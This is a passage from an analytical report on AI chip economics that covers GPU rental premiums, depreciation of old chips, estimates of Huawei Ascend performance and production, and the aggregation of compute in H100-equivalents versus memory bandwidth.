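| GMI Cloud, 2026 | $2.00 | $2.60 | 30% | 0.27–0.54 | 0.39–0.68 |
| Ornn, 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | $4.56 | 39% | 0.08–0.42 | 0.50–1.00 |

We can check the Ornn weights against rents for other chips. The weights predict that a B200 should rent for 2.3 to 2.4 times as much as an H100, and in the same index it rented for 2.1 times as much. They predict that an A100 with 80 GB should rent for 0.58 to 0.62 times as much as an H100, and in Silicon Data's index the ratio was 0.64. Lambda's smaller premium predicts only 0.38 for the A100, so list prices at a single provider probably understate what the market pays for memory.

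The premium fluctuates, though. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* reports an H200 premium of 25 to 30% in July. For the B300, which has more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic than the B200, the November prices from EconoTimes imply a premium of 14%, down from 27% a week earlier. An average over several months would be safer to use than the premium on any one day.

### Hedonic regression

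Economists have a general method for pricing a product's features. A hedonic regression fits the prices of many products to their specifications. For chips, it could take this form:

ln(rent) = month effect + a × ln(throughput) + b × ln(bandwidth) + c × ln(capacity) + contract terms

Each coefficient gives the approximate percentage change in rent for a 1% increase in one resource, with the others held constant. The month effects account for market-wide shortages and gluts. The contract terms adjust for length, provider and any other differences between offers.

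The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explains how such regressions can separate price changes from quality improvements in cloud computing. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies one to the prices of tokens that AI companies sell. It finds that prices at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, about seven times as fast as the decline in an index that tracks each model's own price. Most of the fall doesn't show up in the simpler index because new models tend to enter at about the same price as the models they surpass.

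Neither of them prices the specifications of AI chips. *Agora* (McDougall, Scott and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, but it uses simple ratios instead of a regression. At Google Cloud's prices in early 2025, a dollar bought seven times as much 16-bit throughput on an H100 as on a P100, a much older chip, but 41% less bandwidth. The paper concludes that bandwidth has become the scarce resource and proposes charging customers for the bandwidth they use. A standard set of test programs used an average of 0.62 TB/s on an H100, less than a fifth of the bandwidth the chip offers, but a renter pays for all of it.

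Relying on a hyperscaler's list prices weakens the result. Google charged $11.06 per hour for an H100, about three times SemiAnalysis's index at the time. Such prices may reflect how the company treats old and new products more than what customers would pay for bandwidth.

A proper regression would also have trouble separating the effects of throughput, bandwidth and capacity on price, because the three usually rise together from one chip to the next. The H200 is one of the few exceptions. Purchase prices are also scarce, and Del Sozzo and colleagues have them for only 68 of their 102 Nvidia GPUs. Adding AMD's chips would bring more variety, but their rents also reflect weaker software, and with so few AMD models a regression would struggle to separate the effect of the software from that of the hardware.

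### Old chips and the depreciation dispute

Rents for old chips also bear on whether technology companies overstate their profits. A cloud company spreads the purchase price of its chips over their expected service life, and assuming a longer life makes each year's profit look higher. Amazon cut its assumed life from six years to five in February 2025, according to Friedman. Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* reports that the neocloud Nebius uses four. The investor Michael Burry has accused large technology companies of overstating their profits by assuming lives that are too long.

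CITP takes the same side, disputing Nvidia's position that old training chips can be reused for inference and other computing. It argues that there are too few buyers for them, that new generations arrive too quickly, and that in a building short of power, an old chip takes electricity a newer one could use better. It adds that rents of $2.10 for H100s and $1.35 for A100s barely covered operating costs.

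That last claim looks wrong. With the electricity, hosting and staff costs assumed for the GB300 earlier, running an H100 costs about 40 cents per hour. Both chips were earning several times that much.

The point about power is stronger. At Ornn's September rents, a megawatt of H100s would earn about $2,400 per hour, and a megawatt of B200s about $3,600 to $4,000. That increase is far smaller than the 25-fold efficiency gain CITP cites for Blackwell. But at $40,000 per B200, the price in *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), the extra income would pay for the new chips in about two years if rents didn't fall and the chips were always rented. An owner without spare power could reasonably replace its H100s, which would still be worth running elsewhere.

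Old chips have also held their value better than their peak throughput would suggest. An A100 has about 32% of an H100's 16-bit peak, but in December 2025 it rented for 64% as much, close to its 61% share of the H100's memory bandwidth. An H100 has 44% of a B200's peak, and in September 2026 it rented for 49% as much. Rent also covers the server, power and building, which explains part of the gap. Subtracting 40 cents per hour from both rents for these costs lowers the A100's rent to 56% of the H100's, still far above its 32% share of peak throughput.

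Estimates of how fast the H100 has lost value depend on the price series. *To Store or To Regenerate?* estimates that the purchase price of 16-bit throughput falls by 30% a year, so an old chip's rent would have to fall about as fast to stay competitive with new chips on throughput alone. SemiAnalysis's composite index fell faster than that from late 2023 to October 2025. But the price of one-year contracts fell only 21%, from around $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $2.40 in April 2026. CITP's figure of a 70% fall starts from the peak of the shortage, when some customers paid more than $8 an hour.

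By September 2026, the H100 had been on the market for four years. At $3.28 per hour, one that was always rented out would bring in about $28,700 a year, more than the $26,000 that Epoch AI used as the chip's price in 2025. A four-year life was clearly too short for the first H100s. It is harder to say whether six years is right, because these rents depended on a shortage that may already be ending. The A100's record suggests that six years is possible, since the chip dates from 2020 and still earned well over its running costs at the end of 2025. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* argues that the lifespan used in accounting has little to do with how companies use GPUs, and that tax gives them a reason to prefer larger deductions in the early years.

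Resale prices should settle how quickly chips lose value, but the data are poor. Friedman puts a used H100 at $18,000 to $25,000 in its first year and $7,000 to $12,000 after two years, compared with $25,000 to $40,000 for a new one. IntuitionLabs cites a marketplace estimate for 2026 of $15,000 to $28,000, or 60 to 70% of the price of a new chip. A chip that loses value evenly keeps half its price after three years on a six-year schedule and a quarter on a four-year one. Friedman's figures fit the four-year schedule, while the 2026 estimate fits the six-year one.

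IntuitionLabs warns that its figures are asking prices and indicative ranges, not a market-wide discount. Its sources for the A100 include a price of about $7,800 for refurbished cards and a Reddit comment that used ones sell for $2,000 to $4,000. Lenders seem to share these doubts. Friedman's *The GPU Risk No One is Managing* reports that lenders typically value GPUs held as collateral at 40 to 50% below their price because so few used chips trade.

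### Restricted chips and other distortions

The H20's price was 46% of the H100's, which is inside the range implied by GMI Cloud's rents and just below the range implied by Ornn's. This does not confirm the rental estimates, because the H20's customers in China could not legally buy an H100 and so could not choose between the two at those prices. Chinese policy then changed the market again. IFP reported in December 2025 that regulators had banned imports of the H20 to promote domestic chips, and expected Beijing to subsidise purchases of the H200. Grey-market prices are also hard to compare, because they include a premium for the smuggler's risk and the chips usually come without a warranty or support.

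Nvidia's software also raises its chips' rents, because customers who have written programs for it would have to pay to switch. The software is part of what a chip is worth to a buyer, but it distorts rent-based estimates of the value of the hardware alone, as does the fast networking that many providers include in the rent.

Nvidia's financial ties to its customers can affect prices too. Friedman compares its financing of GPU purchases to Boeing's loans to airlines, except that aircraft last 20 to 30 years and GPUs may become obsolete before the loans are repaid. Nvidia also rents computing capacity from its customers. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Nvidia pays the data-centre company IREN over $18 million per megawatt per year, while Microsoft pays IREN $9.7 million. The contracts may differ in hardware and timing, but Nvidia is not an ordinary buyer, because it supplies the companies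 it rents from.

Demand from outside AI can also affect rents. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) studied a cryptocurrency called Pearl, which people mined mostly on cheap GPUs. Rents for those GPUs rose by 38%, compared with 15% for the H100 and H200, which miners used less. The paper attributes the 23-percentage-point difference to mining, assuming that rents for both groups of GPUs would otherwise have followed the same trend.

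Some chips have hardly any market to observe. The product list on Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* has rental indexes for five Nvidia chips and one AMD chip, but none for Google's TPUs. Google alone sets the price of renting TPUs through its cloud. TPUs also have almost no resale market, so analysts have to infer their value from benchmarks and cost estimates.

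## Estimating what Huawei's Ascend chips deliver

Neither Silicon Data's rental indexes nor InferenceX covers Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Most published measurements come from Huawei or companies that work with it, and they use models those companies tuned for the hardware. Outsiders can still estimate the chips' performance by comparing their specifications with those of a well-tested chip such as the H100, then checking the result against Huawei's own tests.

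### Specifications

The 910B has one processor die. The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies in one package, as does the 950, which went into mass production in early 2026.

*Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang et al., 2026) lists 294.9 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic for the 910B and 378.9 for each die of the 910C. These look like calculated peaks rather than measurements. An Ascend matrix core multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices at a time, which takes 8,192 operations. If each core does this once per cycle, 20 cores at 1.8 GHz give 294.9 TFLOP/s, and 25 cores at 1.85 GHz give 378.9.

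A whole 910C therefore has a peak of about 758 TFLOP/s. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives a total for 384 chips that works out to 781 each. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides its results by a peak of about 1,505 in 8-bit, which corresponds to 752 in 16-bit. It counts 24 matrix cores per die instead of 25, which may explain part of the difference. Confusing dies with chips would cause a much bigger error, making a 910C look half or twice as fast as it is.

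| Chip | 16-bit (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit (TFLOP/s or TOP/s) | 4-bit (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Capacity (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 295 | 590 (inferred) | – | 1.6 | 64 |
| 910C | 752–781 | 1,505 (inferred) | – | 3.2 | 128 |
| 950PR | 500 (inferred) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 128 |
| 950DT | 500 (inferred) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4.0 | 144 or 96 |

*SMC-AI* (2026) gives the same memory figures for the 910C. The 950's figures are Huawei's claims, taken from a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. The two versions of the 950 share a processor die but have different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, and Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory than HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for decode.

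In 8-bit arithmetic, the 950 is about a third slower than the 910C. Huawei shrank each of the two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, leaving 40% less area for arithmetic. Epoch AI's description of the 950 as Huawei's most powerful chip is true only in 4-bit, which the 910C doesn't support. McGuire ranks the 950 below the 910C in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations) because the 950 has a lower TPP.

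### The gap by each measure

The table divides the Ascend figures by those of Nvidia's chips.

| Measure | 910C / H100 | 910C / B200 | 950DT / H100 | 950DT / B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit throughput | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| Memory capacity | 1.60 | 0.71 | 1.80 | 0.80 |

The 950DT has half the H100's peak 8-bit throughput but more memory bandwidth, so it could plausibly beat the H100 at small-batch decode while taking twice as long to train a model. Like the H20, it has a lot of memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic throughput. The 950PR has about half the H100's throughput and about half its bandwidth.

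The 950DT is 6.75 times slower than the newer B300 in 4-bit arithmetic and has half the bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit throughput per dollar, but the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT's price is only a guess, so either chip could easily turn out to offer more bandwidth per dollar.

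### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910Cs with a network fast enough for them to share one large model. Each server has eight 910Cs, four central processors and seven switch chips. A second layer of switches, in four separate racks, connects the 48 servers. This layer has as much capacity as the links that feed it, so all the chips can send data at full speed at once. According to Zuo and colleagues, chips in different servers communicate at over 97% of the bandwidth available inside a server, with less than a microsecond of extra delay.

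Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects its 72 chips with copper cables inside one rack. CloudMatrix spans 16 racks, which is too far for copper alone, so Huawei uses 6,912 optical transceivers. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production. Patel, Nishball and Xie attribute this to its cost, power consumption and poor reliability.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
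|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Dense 16-bit throughput (PFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Links between chips, one direction (TB/s) | 154 | 65 | 2.4 |
| Power (kW, inferred) | about 550 | about 135 | 4.1 |

The ratios for memory and power come from Patel and colleagues, and TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* gives the same two throughput totals. The kilowatt figures assume that a GB200 uses 1.87 kW including overhead, as SemiAnalysis estimates elsewhere. On that assumption, a 910C would use about 1.4 kW, including its share of the network and cooling. This is close to SemiAnalysis's all-in figure for an H200, which has a higher peak throughput.

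CloudMatrix needs 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's rack, 1.9 times as much per unit of bandwidth and 1.2 times as much per terabyte of memory, according to Patel and colleagues. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts power per operation at 2.3 times Nvidia's.

Patel and colleagues argue that China can accept this because it is short of chips but has plenty of electricity. Since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the US grid has in total. The cost breakdown for the GB300 supports their argument. Electricity was 9% of its hourly cost, so using 2.5 times as much would raise the cost of the same work by about 14%, or by about a third if the cost of the building also rose with power use. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips would probably accept that increase.

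The shortage of chips is harder to overcome. CloudMatrix uses 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's rack to get 1.7 times the throughput. Each chip has eight stacks of HBM, so one system needs 3,072. McGuire estimates that, even under aggressive assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 such systems by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 rack-scale systems from Nvidia.

Huawei's next systems are much larger. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960, due a year later, connects 15,488. Epoch AI notes that Huawei cannot give so many chips full-speed connections to one another. The Atlas 950 has eight pods, each with 16 racks of 64 chips. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but chips share the links between racks and pods, so how fast data reaches a distant chip depends on other traffic. Large mixture-of-experts models might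 still run well, because they send many small messages and the software can try to keep those messages between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the bandwidth figures needed to check this.

### Serving DeepSeek-R1

The most detailed test of the 910C is by Zuo and colleagues at Huawei and the Chinese inference company SiliconFlow. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 chips of a CloudMatrix 384. Six groups of 16 chips did prefill, and the other 160 did decode. Those 160 chips have 320 dies, and each die held one expert, some of them spare copies to even out the load. Memory attached to the CPUs stored KV caches for reuse.

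The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the team converted the model to 8-bit integers. On 16 tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the converted model scored within about two points of DeepSeek's own service.

In prefill, each 910C processed 5,655 tokens per second, 90% of the 6,288 that another team had reported for the H100. The paper's headline figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across experts. On the same assumption, the H100 figure is 7,417, so the ratio is still 90%. The 910C's 8-bit peak is only 76% of the H100's, so it processed more tokens relative to its peak than the H100 did.

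The network is a likely reason. Collecting results from experts spread over 256 dies or GPUs took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 360 on H800s in separate servers. The 910C would have a smaller advantage over an NVL72, which also has fast links between all its chips.

During decode, each 910C produced 1,943 tokens per second while serving 96 conversations, each of which received a token every 49.4 milliseconds. Under a stricter limit of 30 milliseconds per token, output fell to 974 tokens per second, and at 15 milliseconds it fell to 538. These figures assume that the model drafts one extra token at each step and that 70% of the drafts are correct. If only half were correct, the highest output would fall from 1,943 to about 1,710 tokens per second.

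*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, published two months later, reports a peak of 2,400 tokens per second at a latency of about 50 milliseconds. Shorter conversations may explain part of the increase, since Zuo and colleagues had already reached 2,360 with prompts half as long. Huawei Cloud usually aims for 35 milliseconds in production, so its ordinary throughput is probably well below the peak.

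### Tokens per second per TFLOPS

Zuo and colleagues conclude that the 910C is more efficient than Nvidia's chips because it delivers more tokens per second for each TFLOP/s of peak throughput. The next table shows this ratio for decode and adds the H20, using Ant Group's results for the same model.

| Chip and test | Tokens per second per chip | Per TFLOP/s of 8-bit peak | Per TB/s of bandwidth |
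|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, Zuo and colleagues | 1,943 | 1.29 | 607 |
| H100, test with SGLang | 2,172 | 1.10 | 648 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test | 2,325 | 1.17 | 694 |
| H800, DeepSeek's service | 1,850 | 0.93 | 552 |
| H20, Ant Group | 714 | 2.41 | 179 |

By this ratio, the H20 scores about twice as high as any other chip in the table, although it delivers only a third as many tokens as the H100. The ratio favors chips with low peak FLOPs. When memory limits decoding, removing half of a chip's arithmetic units would double its score without changing its output. Per unit of bandwidth, the 910C delivers slightly fewer tokens than the H100.

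The ratio is more informative for prefill, where arithmetic is usually the limit, because it shows how much of the chip's peak the software uses. The prefill ratio is 3.76 for the 910C and 3.18 for the H100.

Huawei's low-level software also performs well in the paper. Large 8-bit matrix multiplications reached 77 to 83% of the chip's peak. Latent attention reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed when limited by arithmetic (67% on the H800) and 84% of peak memory bandwidth when limited by memory (90% on the H800). So the hardware can get close to its rated speed, at least on code that Huawei's engineers have optimised for one popular model.

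The H100 and H800 figures come from other teams and date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Nvidia and Huawei have both improved their software since then, and no independent test has compared their chips under the same conditions.

### Training and software

Huawei has trained its Pangu models on thousands of Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion weights, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 chips. It reports an MFU of over 50%, compared with 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. One of the main improvements was better scheduling, which cut the chips' idle time from 30% to 7%. This idle time occurs when each group of chips handles a few layers and has to wait for results from the previous group.

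The high MFU doesn't mean the chips were faster than H100s. If they were 910Bs, which the report doesn't say, 50% MFU would be about 147 TFLOP/s per chip, well under half of what Meta got from each H100. A high MFU is also easier to reach on a 910B because its 16-bit ridge point is lower, at 184 operations per byte compared with 295 for the H100.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model that has 718 billion weights and uses 39 billion of them for each token. Huawei's team started with an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips and reached 30.0% on about 6,000, processing 1.46 million tokens per second. They moved more of the communication inside servers, overlapped it with arithmetic, and temporarily moved some intermediate results out of the chips' limited memory.

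Even 30% may be too high. At six operations per active weight per token, 1.46 million tokens per second works out to about 57 TFLOP/s per chip, or 19% of a 910B's peak. Huawei probably also counts the arithmetic in attention and in an extra layer that predicts further tokens, which this rule leaves out, so comparisons with other teams' MFUs are rough. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that further tuning raised the MFU of a smaller model by 35%, but does not give the MFU itself.

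Huawei also designed these models for its chips. Before training Pangu Ultra MoE, the team simulated about 10,000 model designs on the 910B and chose one of the fastest. The chosen design, with 61 layers, had nearly 15% higher throughput than a similar one with 66. A developer running a model designed for Nvidia's chips on Ascend should expect a lower MFU.

The largest recent example outside Huawei is China Telecom's pretraining of a 285-billion-weight model on 8,192 910Cs, described in *TeleChat to Xing4* (November 2026). The developers found that the chip was strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at other arithmetic and at reading memory. They therefore used 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which put more of the work into large matrix multiplications and raised training throughput by about 10%. They have also released a smaller model trained entirely on Ascend chips. So the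 910C can support large training runs by a company other than Huawei, but the report gives only relative speeds, which are little help in comparing the chip with an H100.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The main problem seems to be CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA.

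Software also makes it harder to serve new models. Ascend users can run vLLM, but only through a separate plug-in that rewrites much of the program. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that the plug-in offered only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips, and that these varied by version. To make this easier, Huawei has published much of CANN's code, and the 950 supports a programming style closer to CUDA's. As more Chinese developers use the chips, they should find and fix more problems.

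### Production, yield and memory

Huawei's output of Ascend chips depends on its supply of processor dies and memory. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Many of the dies came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which made more than 2.9 million of them for Huawei through an intermediary, in breach of US export controls.

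For new dies, Huawei depends mostly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose yields are poor. Yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI considers a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect density, 18% of the 910C's dies would work, compared with 35% of the 950's smaller ones. A wafer would then produce about 3.3 times as many working dies for the 950 as for the 910C, and more than twice the total 8-bit throughput, which makes the 950 a sensible choice even though it is the weaker chip. Actual yields could be higher, since chipmakers can sell some imperfect dies with the faulty cores switched off.

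Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected memory to become the tighter limit. Chinese companies had acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, mostly before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. That is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of these chips.

The table compares the main estimates for 2026 in H100 equivalents, based on peak throughput, with a 910C counting as 0.79 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.51. These values reproduce Epoch AI's total of 880,000.

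| Estimate for 2026 | Ascend chips | Equivalent H100s by peak |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 650,000 |
| Epoch AI, all types and sources of memory | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 1.3 million |

The estimates differ about elevenfold, almost entirely because of chip volume. All three sources give similar figures for each chip's peak throughput, and none adjusts its totals for software. The main question is which types of memory to count. Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate are 950PRs, which need no HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled HBM. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading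 models. If the 950PR proves useful only for prefill, their low forecast for 2026 may be closer to the number of chips that can do every kind of work.

McGuire is also more cautious about 2025, estimating 400,000 chips in the median case and 800,000 in the high case. SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly the higher figure three months earlier, though McGuire describes it as double the highest public estimate. He gives SemiAnalysis's figure as 200,000 to 300,000, which looks more like its forecast for 2026. His high case is therefore better treated as a central estimate, at least for 2025.

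Huawei remains far behind Nvidia in all of these scenarios. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, which puts Huawei's share at just under 4%. McGuire's high case also gives 4%, because he assumes larger Nvidia output as well. The gap is slightly narrower when measured by memory bandwidth, with Epoch AI's mix of Ascend chips worth about 1.15 million H100s, or 5 to 6% of Nvidia's output.

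More Chinese HBM may not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's Chinese suppliers can provide in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's throughput per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7 times Huawei's to about 9 times. Together, these ratios mean that Huawei's output would still be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM.

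Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 a year later, each with twice the performance of its predecessor. The 970 would come close to the B200's peak, four years after that chip appeared. SMIC's manufacturing process will improve only slightly by then, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which make production harder. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits, but not in Ascend chips until 2030.

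### One 910C in H100 terms

For training, the estimate is the 910C's share of the H100's peak, about 0.77, multiplied by the ratio of the 910C's MFU to the H100's. No MFU for the 910C is available, so the estimate uses the Pangu results instead. Pangu Ultra MoE reached 30%, and Nvidia's Megatron Core software reached 37% when training the DeepSeek-V3 design on H100s, which gives 0.62. Using either the 18.9% that Huawei reached before tuning or the 19% from the simpler way of counting operations gives 0.39. If the 910C matched the H100's MFU, it would be worth 0.77 of an H100. The dense Pangu model would imply an even higher value, but Huawei designed it for its own hardware and probably trained it on a different chip.

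For decode, the specifications suggest that the 910C nearly matches the H100. With Llama 3 70B on eight pooled chips, 4,096 tokens per conversation and the same token speed for each user, the step-time formula gives about 33,800 tokens per second for the 910Cs and 35,600 for the H100s, a ratio of 0.95. On DeepSeek-R1, the 910C's measured output was 0.89 times the H100's and 0.84 times the H800's in DeepSeek's test. It was 1.05 times the output of DeepSeek's public service, but a controlled test usually has an advantage over a service with real customers.

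McGuire reports a lower figure from DeepSeek's researchers, who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100. The figure is weak evidence because McGuire doesn't give the workload and elsewhere names the H200 as the comparison chip. It is still a reasonable low estimate for a customer without Huawei's engineers.

| Use | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
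| Decode | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.0 |

The ranges apply to large clusters and to customers who can get their model running. A 910C could be worth several H100s to someone running a 70-billion-weight model on one chip, because the weights leave little memory free on an H100. By the step-time formula, a single 910C could produce about 2,150 tokens per second, compared with 590 for an H100, though the user would have to split the weights between the 910C's two dies.

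## Adding unlike chips into one total

A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s by peak throughput, but about 1.2 million by memory bandwidth or capacity. Analysts who add up the chips of a company, a country or the world have to pick one of these measures, and they usually pick peak throughput.

### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, counts chips in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit performance by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. Epoch AI chose 8-bit because it believes leading labs now use that format widely for both inference and training. Other formats would usually give similar ratios.

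Companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates most of the numbers from revenue. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's AI computing revenue among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price per chip. For example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in spring 2025, which at about $11,400 each is roughly 400,000 chips. For Google, Epoch AI estimates what the company pays Broadcom, which arranges the production of TPUs, and divides that by an estimated price per chip. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one disclosure about Trainium2, and for Huawei, on outside analysts.

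Nvidia's sales figures provide a check on the method. Its chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The overestimate for Hopper partly offsets the underestimate for Blackwell, leaving a difference of about 5% of the world total in H100-equivalents. The other companies' figures are less certain.

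The next table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. They start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others, and end in late 2025.

| Designer | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 | 63% |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 | 17% |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 1.9 | 10% |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4% |
| Total | 20.7 | 18.1 | 100% |

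The total has grown a lot since then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the throughput sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s at the end of 2025 and estimates that they provide roughly 40% of the world's throughput, which implies a total of about 21 million H100-equivalents. If the total grew as fast as sales, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

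### Total memory bandwidth

Epoch AI has also estimated that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, equal to that of 21 million H100s. This is close to the 18 million in the table. The choice of unit makes little difference to the world total because most of the chips in it have a similar ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth as the H100.

Bandwidth is harder to count than throughput. Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, which doesn't affect a count of H100-equivalents because each chip counts as one. But the two chips have different bandwidths, so Epoch AI had to estimate the H200's share of sales in each quarter. It assumed a typical S-shaped production ramp and fitted it to six pieces of evidence, including reports implying that Nvidia had made about 2 million H200s. Its 90% confidence interval for total bandwidth is 68 to 75 million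 TB/s.

Epoch AI reports that bandwidth grew 4.1 times a year and throughput 3.4 times, but throughput appears to have grown faster in its quarterly data. From the end of 2022 to late 2025, cumulative throughput rose about 64-fold and cumulative bandwidth at most 44-fold. This makes sense because the A100, the main chip of 2022, has twice as much bandwidth per unit of throughput as the B300. Epoch AI may have fitted one growth rate to quarterly sales and the other to the running total, which grows faster at first.

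The bandwidth series counts only HBM, so it omits on-chip SRAM and leaves out Groq and Cerebras. Adding SRAM would distort the total more than omitting it does. About 3,300 Cerebras wafers would double the world's bandwidth, although they hold no more data than 1,800 H100s. The series also misses Huawei's 950PR. The 750,000 of these chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would have as much bandwidth as about 360,000 H100s.

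### China's chips by throughput and by bandwidth

The choice of unit matters much more for China because half of the chips in the next table are H20s. The table uses Epoch AI's sales estimates for Huawei's chips and for the Nvidia models designed for China. One of these Nvidia models, the A800, is an A100 with slower links. The bandwidth column is based on the specifications given earlier.

| Chip | Units (thousands) | H100s by throughput (thousands) | H100s by bandwidth (thousands) |
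|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | 121 | 38 | 72 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495 | 224 | 1,785 |
| Huawei 910B | 600 | 209 | 287 |
| Huawei 910C | 650 | 499 | 621 |
| Total | 2,982 | 1,086 | 2,881 |

These chips make up 6% of the world's throughput and 14% of its memory bandwidth. The count leaves out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

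Whether China's computing power is mostly home-made depends on the unit. Huawei supplied 65% of the table's total throughput but only 31% of its bandwidth, while the H20 supplied 21% of the throughput and 62% of the bandwidth. Someone who looked only at H100-equivalents could conclude that selling the H20 to China made little difference, even though it supplied most of the bandwidth.

The US is far ahead whether compute is measured by throughput or bandwidth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. This estimate relies on customs records, covers a later period than the table, and probably includes chips that the table misses. Switching from throughput to bandwidth multiplies China's share in the table by 2.3. Applying the same factor to the 10% would give China 23%,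 and the US would still have more than twice as much. The 23% is probably too high, because H20 sales had almost stopped by late 2025 while other chips kept selling.

American production is also growing fast. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Their combined throughput is almost twice that of all the Chinese chips in the table.

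### The case for counting throughput

Epoch AI calls its measure an imperfect proxy, but argues that operations per second are the most useful single figure because AI chips exist to perform operations. Counting chips would be worse. The about 2.4 million small TPU v5e chips that Google had bought by early 2025 have less total throughput than 190,000 B300s.

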